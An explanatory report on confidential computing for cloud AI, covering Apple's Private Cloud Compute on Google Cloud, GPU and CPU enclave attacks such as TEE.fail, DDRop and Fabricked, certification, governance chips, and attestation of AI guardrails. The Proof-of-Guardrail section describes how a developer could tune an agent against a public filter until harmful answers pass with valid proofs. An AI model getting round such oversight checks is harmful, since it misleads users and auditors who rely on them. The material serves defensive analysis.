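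Paid auditors have examined a narrower subject, Apple's provisioning system, which is how the company prepares servers, keeps checking them and protects the information on them. Ernst & Young's opinion appears in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025), which covers July 2024 to July 2025. Apple now issues these reports every quarter and says they offer no assurance about its AI services. The latest report listed in July 2026 covers the year to April 30, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google.

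### The expansion to Google Cloud

Apple built its newest models with Google, using technology from Google's Gemini models. Apple said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools, would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple also continues to use its own servers, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*.

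*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the system, describes hardware protections from three companies. Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machine, Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processors run the model under their own protections, and Google's Titan security chip helps verify the machine as it starts.

Apple does not consider this sufficient, because an attacker who controls the host may still learn secrets from a confidential virtual machine through side channels. Apple therefore puts the host's operating system and firmware back into the trusted computing base, and tries to make the host trustworthy in the same way as the rest of the system, with published software and no privileged access. Google and Apple wrote an open-source host system for this purpose.

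Two other measures deal with hardware that Apple does not own. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, to make it harder to add a tampered machine unnoticed. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, at least two roots of trust from independent vendors must support the attestation of its software.

| Task | Whom users trusted in 2024 | Whom they trust on Google Cloud |
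|---|---|---|
| Make the chips and vouch for their keys | Apple | Intel, Nvidia and Google |
| Isolate a request while the model works on it | Apple | Intel for the virtual machine, Nvidia for the graphics processor |
| Verify the machine's start-up | Apple | Google's Titan, with other vendors' roots of trust |
| Write the host software | Apple | Apple and Google |
| Guard the buildings and machines | Apple | Google, with Apple's ledger as a check |
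| Approve the software that phones accept | Apple | Apple |
| Hide the phone's internet address | An outside relay company | An outside relay company |

InfoQ concludes from the second measure that an attacker who compromises one vendor cannot break the chain of verification. That is reasonable for attestation, but isolation works differently. Say there is a 2% chance that someone compromises any given vendor's technology, independently of the others. A forger who needs two vendors' signatures succeeds with probability

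$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004,$$

or 0.04%. But the user's text is readable inside both the Intel virtual machine and the Nvidia processor, so a failure of either one can expose it. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^2 \approx 0.04,$$

or 4%. The percentages are invented, but the difference is real. A second root of trust makes a false report harder to produce, while a second kind of chip adds another place where the data can leak.

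InfoQ also quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. If the design works, Google has no readable conversations to hand over. An order to tamper with the machines would be more worrying, since Google has physical control of them. The ledger and the separate roots of trust are the defences against tampering, so protection from such an order depends heavily on whether they are fully in place.

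### What was ready and what came later

It is unclear which protections users had on the first day. Apple said it had built the ledger and the other protections, but also that the Google service would ramp up "towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It did not say which were missing. It promised to publish all the program files, provide research tools and access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year.

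More detail followed in June. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) covers a conference talk by Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, who ranked cloud AI services on four levels. Level 0 relies mostly on company policy. Level 1 adds sealed, auditable machines, level 2 adds public verification and protection against targeting, and level 3 adds defences against side channels and supply-chain tampering. Apple devised the scale, and its top level closely matches what Apple says it has built.

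*Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that Apple added a notice in early July for features that send data to Google's servers. Apple does not appear to have announced since then that the full set of protections is running. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' online documents, captured a new table of contents for Apple's security guide in which no chapter title mentions Google Cloud. The capture is undated, and the titles are weak evidence because a chapter on hardware could discuss Google's machines without naming them in its title. As of December 2026, the full protections on Google Cloud are best treated as promised but not confirmed.

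The new chapters show the service turning into a platform for agents. One component coordinates tools across several servers. Another keeps a connection open during a conversation and carries a limited amount of information from one request to the next, which complicates the original promise to keep nothing after each reply. Servers can also check one another's attestations for the phone. For lookups outside the protected servers, Apple lists private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching a record without revealing which one. WhatsApp's AI, by comparison, sends its web searches to Meta in readable form.

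### How a graphics processor joins the protected system

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so a TEE that covered only the main processor would leave the model and the conversation exposed once they reached the GPU. Nvidia first offered confidential computing in its Hopper generation of GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines how it works on the H100, a Hopper chip. Nvidia publishes little about the design, so the team, mostly from IBM Research, pieced it together from patents, talks and experiments on the driver that runs in the operating system, the only part with open source code. Some of their account is informed guesswork, which they label as such.

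The GPU always works with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. In outline, a session runs like this:

1. The GPU starts its internal security processors one after another, checking that each piece of firmware has a valid signature from Nvidia.
2. The driver in the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU using SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The two sides establish a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, for different channels and directions.
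3. The virtual machine collects the GPU's certificates and traces them to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of that root, in case somebody has tampered with the driver, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. The GPU signs a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings. The virtual machine compares them with reference values from Nvidia, and if everything matches, the user can allow the GPU to start work.
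5. To send a prompt, the virtual machine encrypts it in private memory and copies the result to a staging buffer, an area that the GPU and the host can both read. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into protected memory.
6. The reply comes back the same way under a different key. Both sides also keep a counter that advances with each message, so a replayed message fails the check.
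7. Before the GPU moves to another virtual machine, it erases its memory and the session's keys.

The identity check runs in one direction. The GPU proves its identity to the virtual machine, which proves its own identity to the outside world through the main processor's attestation. A remote user therefore depends on both reports and on the link between them. The TEE.fail attack, which needs physical access to a server, showed that attackers can forge assurances about accelerators.

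Gu and colleagues also examined what a hostile host could learn. It could not read the messages in the staging buffer, but their headers, which sometimes revealed the type of command, were in plain text, as was a table of memory addresses. They timed 4,394 transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer might infer something about a transfer's size from its timing. They recommended encrypting the headers and disguising the timing, and reported their findings to Nvidia. These leaks concern the traffic, not the text of anyone's prompt, but they make Nvidia's assurance that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data seem a little too broad.

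Apple intends to let the public check every component, including firmware. If it does this for the Nvidia GPU, researchers will be able to examine things that Gu and colleagues had to infer because Nvidia keeps its firmware secret.

### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. The main processor encrypts what it writes to memory because its memory chips are separate parts that someone could tap, but the H100's memory is in the same package as its computing cores. Nvidia considered it impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the connections inside, so it excluded that attack from the threat model. An access-control system protects the memory instead. Most of the memory, for example 90%, becomes a protected region that the host cannot read or write directly, and a firewall hides most of the chip's control registers, which hold its settings and status.

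Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole control area, about 4.2 million locations, with protection off and then on. The share of locations that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. The researchers could not tell what these locations were for and asked Nvidia to explain them.

It is less certain whether Blackwell, the generation that Apple uses, encrypts its GPU memory. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that confidential computing keeps data "encrypted and isolated" while in use. That is accurate for the virtual machine's memory on the Intel processor, but it does not establish that the GPU encrypts its own. Nvidia's description of Apple's service lists encrypted paths between components, remote attestation and hardware-based trust, but not encryption of GPU memory. Nvidia's claims for Rubin, the next generation, concern secure execution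 across the main processor and the GPU, and they also leave the question open. Buyers worried about physical attacks may want to ask Nvidia directly, since neither chip can be assumed to encrypt its memory.

Connections between GPUs are another weak point. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes and needs at least three 80-gigabyte H100s. When Gu and colleagues ran their tests, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU. Even if it could have used several, Hopper GPUs would have sent data to each other unencrypted. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to encrypt those links and to support trusted I/O, which lets an approved GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted connection. This removes the staging buffer and much of the software encryption.

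### What it costs in speed

The delay from encryption depends on how much data moves between the processors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an ordinary connection moves 50 gigabytes a second and software encryption cuts this to five. A prompt of 4,000 words is about 24 kilobytes and takes roughly five microseconds even at the slower rate, which is too little to notice. But if the model is too big for the GPU and the server has to load 10 gigabytes of it from main memory, the transfer takes two seconds instead of 0.2. Testing a small model that fits in the GPU therefore can't show how much encryption would slow a large one that doesn't.

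For transfers of 256 bytes or less, Gu and colleagues found that the command itself took most of the time and the amount of data made little difference. Fixed delays like this matter less when a server handles many requests together, which may partly explain why the small language model that Cai and colleagues tested lost less of its speed to the TEE with many simultaneous requests than with one. Their test doesn't show how much Apple's much larger models would slow down on Blackwell, and Apple, Google and Nvidia gave no measured slowdown when they announced the service.

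### What the Vera Rubin racks add

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that operates as a single accelerator. Its most important change for confidential computing is the new main processor, Vera. Nvidia lists confidential computing as supported on Vera but not on its predecessor, Grace. A rack built around Grace therefore could not provide the confidential virtual machine that a protected GPU needs, which is one practical reason to pair Nvidia's GPUs with Intel or AMD processors.

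Nvidia's Vera CPU supports confidential computing across its connection to the GPU and across systems with several CPUs. Large models would benefit most from this protection, because they have to run across many GPUs and any unprotected link in the rack exposes their data. Nvidia says the protection preserves performance but gives no measured comparison. The CPU and GPU also share one memory address space over a link that carries 1.8 terabytes a second, so programs need to copy less data between them.

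Nvidia makes both the Vera processor and the Rubin GPU in the tighter design, so their attestations would not count as independent under Apple's requirements. Apple would still need another company's chip, such as Google's Titan, to provide the second root of trust.

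## TEE.fail: attackers with physical access and what vendors exclude

WhatsApp's AI service and the Google-hosted part of Apple's both handle readable text in data centres whose operators the users should not have to trust. If somebody there opens a server, the main protection left is memory encryption. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed they could defeat this encryption on current Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. Both chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such an attack.

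### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

A processor encrypts the data it sends to its memory modules because anyone who taps the wires between them can record the traffic. Full protection would have three properties. *Secrecy* means that someone who records the traffic can't learn what it contains. *Integrity* means that the processor detects any change someone else makes to the data. *Freshness* means that it also detects when someone replaces current data with an older copy.

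Integrity and freshness are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent may spend $500 a day and the server's memory holds what remains of the allowance. If an attacker overwrites this number with random bits, the data will fail an integrity check. But the attacker could copy the encrypted number in the morning, when it is $500, and restore it in the afternoon, when only $20 is left. The restored data would pass the integrity check because the processor wrote it at that address with the right key, so only a freshness check would catch the change. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares memory without freshness to a locked notebook that has no page numbers or dates.

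Intel's early SGX chips, made for personal computers, protected memory against reading, tampering and replay. But they could protect only 512 megabytes, and a cloud server may need a terabyte. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that SGX lost its protection against tampering and replay when it moved to servers.

A rough calculation shows why size matters. One way to provide freshness is to give every 64-byte block of memory a counter, which goes up at each write, and a tag computed from the data and the counter. If each takes eight bytes, a terabyte of data needs another quarter of a terabyte for counters and tags. The counters also need protection, so the processor arranges them in a tree of hashes, like the one in Apple's public log, and keeps the root on the chip. If each node covers eight below it, the number of levels $L$ must satisfy

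$$8^L \geq \frac{\text{memory size}}{64\ \text{bytes}}.$$

$L$ is 8 for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. Without caching, each read from a terabyte of memory could therefore require a dozen more. Caching avoids many of these extra reads, but the loss of speed and capacity is still considerable.

Server designs left out replay protection. Intel says its standard server memory encryption provides "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, and no protection of integrity or against replay. TDX also has an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check, but this mode does not prevent replay either.

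### How repeated ciphertext gives data away

Even the secrecy is incomplete, because the encryption is deterministic. The encrypted form, or ciphertext, depends only on the key $k$, the address $a$ and the value $v$:

$$C = E_k(a, v).$$

The same value at a different address produces a different ciphertext, but the same value at the same address always produces the same one.

Suppose an agent assesses loan applications and writes each decision to the same memory address. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened. In the last column, the processor also mixes a counter that changes with every write into the encryption.

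| Applicant | Decision | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | refuse | d904 | d904 |
| 3 | approve | 7c1e | 21fa |
| 4 | approve | 7c1e | b36d |
| 5 | refuse | d904 | 0e58 |

Someone who taps the memory wires sees only the ciphertexts, but in the deterministic column they can see that applicants 1, 3 and 4 received the same decision. If the eavesdropper is applicant 1 and has received an approval letter, they can work out the other four decisions without obtaining the key or breaking the cipher. With a counter, no ciphertext repeats, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the decisions.

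This works only for data with few possible values, because a long random number will practically never repeat by chance. Cryptographic keys are long and random, but software may process a key in small pieces that each have few possible values.

### What the researchers recovered

TEE.fail used this weakness to recover secret keys. The researchers needed administrator control of the operating system and physical access to the server, where they placed a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had estimated the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and judge it within the reach of hobbyists.

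TEE.fail extracted the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX from machines that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. In the earlier email example, the operator could not write the expected hash into the report because that broke the signature. An operator with a stolen attestation key can sign the altered report, so all three of the laptop's checks pass even though the program runs outside any TEE.

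The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys that a standard cryptography program was using inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. Their Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the host's software from watching encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from monitoring the wires that carry it. Because the keys belonged to the program and not to AMD's attestation system, the theft exposes the program's secrets but doesn't by itself let the attacker forge attestation reports for other machines.

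The Intel result also let the researchers give remote users false assurances about Nvidia's GPUs, because those users rely on the main processor's attestation to verify the virtual machine that checks the GPU. With a forged Intel report, the researchers could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications without protection this way, including a front end for a language model, and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

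TEE.fail also demonstrated attacks on blockchain services, where the operator is especially likely to be the attacker because people can often join with their own hardware. It showed that an operator on BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month for the Ethereum network, could secretly trade ahead of users. The attack on Secret, a network for confidential contracts, obtained the master key that protected every contract. That attack took a key directly from the application's TEE, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have stopped it.

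### The attacks before and after

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared about a month earlier. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that they worked only on older DDR4 memory, whereas TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory used with the latest TEEs. WireTap, like TEE.fail, only observed memory traffic. Battering RAM interfered with memory, using a device that cost about $50, and could compromise attestation and plant backdoors in protected programs. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that such an attack might realistically come from rogue cloud employees, data centre technicians, law enforcement, or someone who tampers with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

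DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, extended memory interference attacks to DDR5. Its device costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software. The device makes the server lose selected writes to memory, and because the processor doesn't check that data is fresh, it keeps using old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues read a victim's protected memory and then restored it so that the victim showed no sign of tampering. They also made their own virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one, which the optional integrity mode does not prevent. DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, though they forged the attestation reports on Intel.

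The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack of its kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Programs can partly counter listening attacks by not repeating sensitive values in memory. Customers can do much less about DDRop because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the victim's software.

### Out of scope

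Intel's brief official response, *TEE.fail* (2025), concludes that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes because AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope, and it refers readers to the list of threats in the company's technical paper on SEV-SNP. Arm, which designs a rival technology, took the same position on the Battering RAM attack, according to The Hacker News (2025).

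In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) accepts that the attacks need physical access but argues that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Cloud companies offer these products to customers who don't want to trust the cloud company, which owns the building and so has physical access to the servers.

The vendors are right that they stated the exclusion in advance, AMD in a 2020 paper and Intel in a 2021 statement. The exclusion also makes sense for some customers. A bank may trust a cloud company's guards and cameras but not every administrator who can log in remotely, and a TEE helps protect it against those administrators. But the ANSSI threat model lists a malicious administrator and a person with physical access as separate attackers, and a hostile cloud company is both. For a customer who distrusts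 the company itself, Schneier's objection seems decisive.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. The researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. That commits the company further to protecting large memories, where ensuring freshness adds substantial overhead.

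The practical remedy so far is to check where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues describe services that accept only machines in known secure data centres, or only individually approved processors. Apple's ledger of Google machines and Meta's published list of processors serve a similar purpose. These checks make a key stolen from an unapproved server useless, but an insider at an approved data centre could still steal a working one. Users therefore still rely partly on the data centre's physical security, which attestation was meant to make less important.

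Vendors also exclude some software attacks. In 2026, researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google published TDXRay, a method that lets a malicious host infer sensitive data by watching a TDX machine's patterns of memory use. Intel, in *TDXRay* (2026), leaves the remedy to developers of the software inside the TEE, who can follow its guidance on side channels. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, classes the techniques as known and out of scope for its products.

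### Fabricked, an attack inside the scope

These products are designed to stop a host from attacking a confidential virtual machine using only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed such an attack, called Fabricked, on AMD's SEV-SNP.

A modern AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. One component, a security processor, is the root of trust for SEV-SNP and sets up a table in memory that records who may use each page. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the researchers' own explanation, traces the flaw to AMD's decision to let the machine's start-up firmware configure the network's routes, made when that firmware was trusted. SEV-SNP treats the firmware as hostile because the cloud provider controls it, but the firmware could still change the routes. The security processor's writes to the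 table could therefore fail to arrive without the processor detecting the failure.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the Fabricked attack worked every time and required no physical access and no code inside the victim's machine. It gave the host full access to the protected memory and the ability to forge attestation reports.

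AMD responded to this flaw quite differently than it did to TEE.fail. The researchers reported the flaw in August 2025, and AMD released fixes for its main server processors in November and December, months before the public disclosure. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the flaw a CVE number and lists the minimum firmware version that customers should require in an attestation report. The minimum version matters most to a remote user, because a provider can leave a server unpatched, but a customer who checks the version, as the WhatsApp app does, can refuse the server. AMD rated the severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting only a loss of integrity. That rating looks lenient, since the researchers could also read the protected memory.

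| | TEE.fail | Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Physical access and administrator control | Control of the host's software |
| Forged attestation | Yes, for Intel | Yes, for AMD |
| Within the vendor's threat model | No | Yes |
| Vendor's response | No fix planned | Firmware updates and a version to check for |

Despite the fix, *Mior* (2026), released in September, describes another software-only attack that misroutes the security processor's traffic in a different way and again lets the attacker access protected memory and forge reports. The Fabricked team's overview argues that the network is too complicated to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale. *SKYFALL* uses a different weakness, in how AMD processors look up recently used data, to let privileged software read data from confidential virtual machines. AMD has assigned it a CVE number too. When a flaw is within scope,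 the vendor accepts responsibility for it, but customers still have to expect more flaws and keep raising the minimum version they accept.

### What a security certificate covers

Vendors write their own scope statements, but certification schemes require them to state the scope in a set form and have an independent laboratory test the product against that scope.

Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating almost any security product. The vendor first writes a *security target*, which identifies the exact product and version under evaluation, the threats it resists, the functions that resist them, and the assumptions about its surroundings. A *protection profile* is a reusable template for a type of product, such as a smart card, so buyers can compare products from different vendors on equal terms. A laboratory then evaluates the product, and a national authority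 issues the certificate.

A security target for a server processor might assume that the operator keeps the machine in a locked room and admits only trustworthy staff. An attack like TEE.fail would break that assumption rather than disprove a claim, so the certificate would still be accurate. But it would be of little help to someone who distrusts the operator.

Buyers also tend to misread the grades. Common Criteria's assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a product with a modest security target can earn a high level. A separate part of the evaluation grades the capability of the attacker the product withstood, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack would need. These estimates go out of date, as the equipment part did when TEE.fail cut the price of intercepting server memory from $170,000 to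 under $1,000.

FIPS 140-3 is narrower. It is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and encrypt data, and the United States and Canada run the validation programme together. The vendor draws a boundary around the module, and the certificate names the tested versions. There are four levels, which differ most visibly in physical protection:

| Level | Main physical requirement |
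|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with keys erased if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once |

A module's overall level is the lowest it receives in any area of the standard, so strong cryptography can't make up for a weak physical enclosure. Even a Level 4 rating would cover only what is inside the module's boundary. If the boundary encloses just the encryption circuit in a processor, the wires to the memory modules are outside it. The laboratory can correctly find that the circuit encrypts as specified, while an attacker reading those wires can still learn about the data from repeated ciphertexts.

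Hardware security modules, the devices in which banks and certificate authorities keep their most important keys, often meet Level 3 and sometimes Level 4. They are much easier to enclose than an AI server because they hold little data and do limited work.

### Chips that report on their owners

A TEE normally protects a customer from whoever owns the machine. Under some proposals for governing AI, the chip would instead give a regulator or treaty partner evidence about its owner. The owner would then be the suspected attacker, with years of private access to the hardware.

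Training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can produce. Unlike software, chips are physical objects that officials can count and trace. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors could later compare these records with the training runs the owner had declared. Two rival governments might accept a limit on training if each could check the other this way, without handing over its models or stationing inspectors in every data centre. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that much of the necessary technology already exists in commercial chips.

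A more modest proposal is for chips to confirm where they are, to help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require this of advanced chips sold abroad. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and replies. If the round trip takes time $t$, the distance is at most

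$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther off by delaying the reply but can't make it seem closer.

A location check based on response times works only while the signing key stays in the chip. An owner who extracts the key can put it in an ordinary computer in an approved country and ship the chip somewhere else. The computer's replies will arrive on time with valid signatures. TEE.fail did not extract keys from Nvidia's chips, but it is a warning for any scheme that relies on keys in hardware controlled by the party being checked. Cloud customers can insist on processors in a trusted data centre, but that remedy is unavailable here because the party being checked owns the data centre.

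Such a chip therefore needs more tamper resistance than current server TEEs offer. It should keep its key and reporting functions inside a package that is hard to open without damage. Each chip also needs its own key, so that breaking one doesn't break them all. The total cost of cheating on $n$ chips is roughly

$$F + pn,$$

where $F$ is the cost of developing the attack and $p$ is the cost of applying it to each chip. Publication can bring $F$ close to zero, as DDRop's authors did for their attack when they released its designs. A defence that lasts has to keep $p$ high. At $10,000 per chip, cheating on 20,000 chips would cost $200 million. At $100, it would cost $2 million, which is trivial beside the price of the chips.

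Perfect resistance may be unnecessary if inspectors can visit. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 registered chips, and an inspector picks 30 at random. The chance of missing every altered chip is about

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04,$$

or 4%. For this to work, tampering has to leave marks that the owner can't hide, and the owner must not be able to choose the sample. It also works only against owners who care about being caught. A government that has decided to abandon a treaty may not mind broken seals, and then the chip itself has to resist or stop working.

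Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that AMD was building protection against physical attack into the back of its silicon. The chip pictured is a Versal, a reconfigurable processor, not one of the EPYC processors that run SEV-SNP. A large AI accelerator is also harder to seal than a bank's security module because it gives off a lot of heat and needs fast connections to hundreds of other accelerators.

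Nvidia opposes mandatory controls of this kind. In an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, it argued that building secret access or a remote off switch into chips would create a weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. The argument is strong against an off switch, since whoever steals the switch's key could disable hospitals and power companies along with data centres. It is weaker against a chip that only signs its location when asked, because that gives an outsider no control over the machine, but buyers may not believe that the chip does only that. A few days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied installing. Suspicious buyers could turn to other suppliers, and a regulator that required location reports would then receive none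 from them.

Even accurate reports would give an inspector limited information. A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing, and a record of weights shows little unless the inspector can connect it to a declared training run. Millions of AI chips already in use lack the new functions. A treaty partner also has to trust the manufacturer, which may be in the rival's country, and the owner needs to know that the chip discloses only what the treaty requires. Both sides could check the chip more easily if the manufacturer published its design and firmware, but this would also help an owner trying to get around them.

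## Proof-of-Guardrail: what attestation can say about an agent

Meta and Apple use attestation to convince users that nobody at the data centre can read their text. A developer can also use it to support a claim about how an AI agent works. Suppose someone runs a financial advice bot on a messaging app and advertises that every answer passes through a safety filter, or guardrail. Users see only the answers, so they can't tell whether the filter exists. The developer could settle the matter by publishing the whole agent, but competitors could then copy the prompts and settings that may make it valuable.

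*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a particular public filter ran on an answer while keeping the rest of the agent private. The system is meant to catch a developer who skips the filter or secretly runs a weaker version. It doesn't hide conversations from the developer, who usually relays the messages and can therefore read them.

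### How the proof works

The main component is a wrapper program, $f$, whose code is public. It contains the guardrail $g$ and controls everything that goes into and out of the agent, including tool calls.

1. The developer starts $f$ in a TEE, and the hardware records its measurement, $m$.
2. The developer loads the private agent, $A$, into the running program as a secret input. Because $A$ arrives after the measurement, it has no effect on $m$.
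3. A user sends a question, $x$. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces the response $r = g(x, A)$.
4. The wrapper computes a commitment, $d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$, and the TEE signs an attestation that contains $m$ and $d$.
5. The user receives the response and the attestation and checks them.

The user checks the signature, which rules out an attestation that the developer invented or altered. The user also computes the measurement of the public code and compares it with $m$, which will differ if the developer removed the filter or changed a line of it. The user then hashes the question and answer and compares the result with $d$, which stops the developer from attaching a genuine attestation to an answer that never went through the filter.

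Loading unmeasured material into a TEE is normally a weakness, and auditors found a version of it in WhatsApp's system. Proof-of-Guardrail relies on it to keep the agent private, so the wrapper must withstand whatever the developer loads. If the agent could run its own commands inside the TEE, it could bypass the filter without changing $m$. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, which cannot execute by themselves.

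The commitment also contains no random number from the user, so an attestation from last month would pass the same checks if the question and answer were identical. A user who wants current advice could avoid this by adding a unique phrase to the question.

### The experiment

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and answers messages for its owner, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the model. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, a TEE on Amazon's cloud servers. Users therefore have to trust Amazon, which signs the attestations and controls the hardware. That seems reasonable when the concern is a dishonest developer, because someone who rents a server from Amazon can't open it and tap its memory, as the TEE.fail researchers did with their own server.

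The team altered a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. The checks detected every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect such changes, so the result mainly shows that the team implemented them correctly.

Proof-of-Guardrail tests two filters. Llama Guard 3 is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a tool that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web.

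| Task | Ordinary server | With proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent's response in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a basic server that can run OpenClaw without a TEE, a difference of about $130 a month. Most of the extra cost comes from needing a larger machine, because a Nitro Enclave has to hold the filter's whole software environment in memory.

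A demonstration on Telegram was weaker than the full design because it committed only to the answer, not to the question. A developer could take a filtered "Yes, that's safe" about a savings account and present it, with a valid attestation, as the answer to a question about a new cryptocurrency. The agent also submits its intended answer for attestation before it writes the reply, so the reply has to match that text exactly. In the paper's printed conversation, the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole", but the reply on screen begins "No. You should not put the entire", so the hashes would not match. The same reply includes the line "tee_verified: true", which is only text from the model, so a user has to run the check outside the chat.

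### Why a working filter is not a safe agent

The filter that the attestation vouches for may not be very good. Jin and colleagues measured the precision of Llama Guard 3, which is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and its recall, the share of unsafe items that it flags. For unsafe content, precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.54. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 0.54}{0.59 + 0.54} \approx 0.56.$$

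At these rates, the filter would catch 54 of every 100 unsafe items and wrongly flag about 38 harmless ones. The other 46 unsafe items could reach users with valid attestations. Loki did better at detecting false claims, with an F1 of 0.76.

A more accurate filter would help more against accidents than against a dishonest developer. The filter's code must be public for users to compute its measurement, so the developer can also study the code and test the agent against the filter in private until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof and still misleads its readers. They say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, and they advise users to accept it only for filters that the research community considers best practice.

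Another option is to audit the private agent's code. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests that a language model could do this inside a TEE, so that the code never leaves it. An audit would cover more than the filter, but users would then depend on the model, and a developer might learn to fool it too.

### Attesting that a model passed a test

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues had already used TEEs in *Attestable Audits* (2025) to prove that a model received a stated score on a stated test. Their design is for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the provider can't prepare the model for them.

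Both sides check the TEE's attestation and send their encrypted material to the TEE. The TEE runs the test and publishes an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When the provider later offers the model to users, another TEE looks up this record and loads the model only if its hash matches. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

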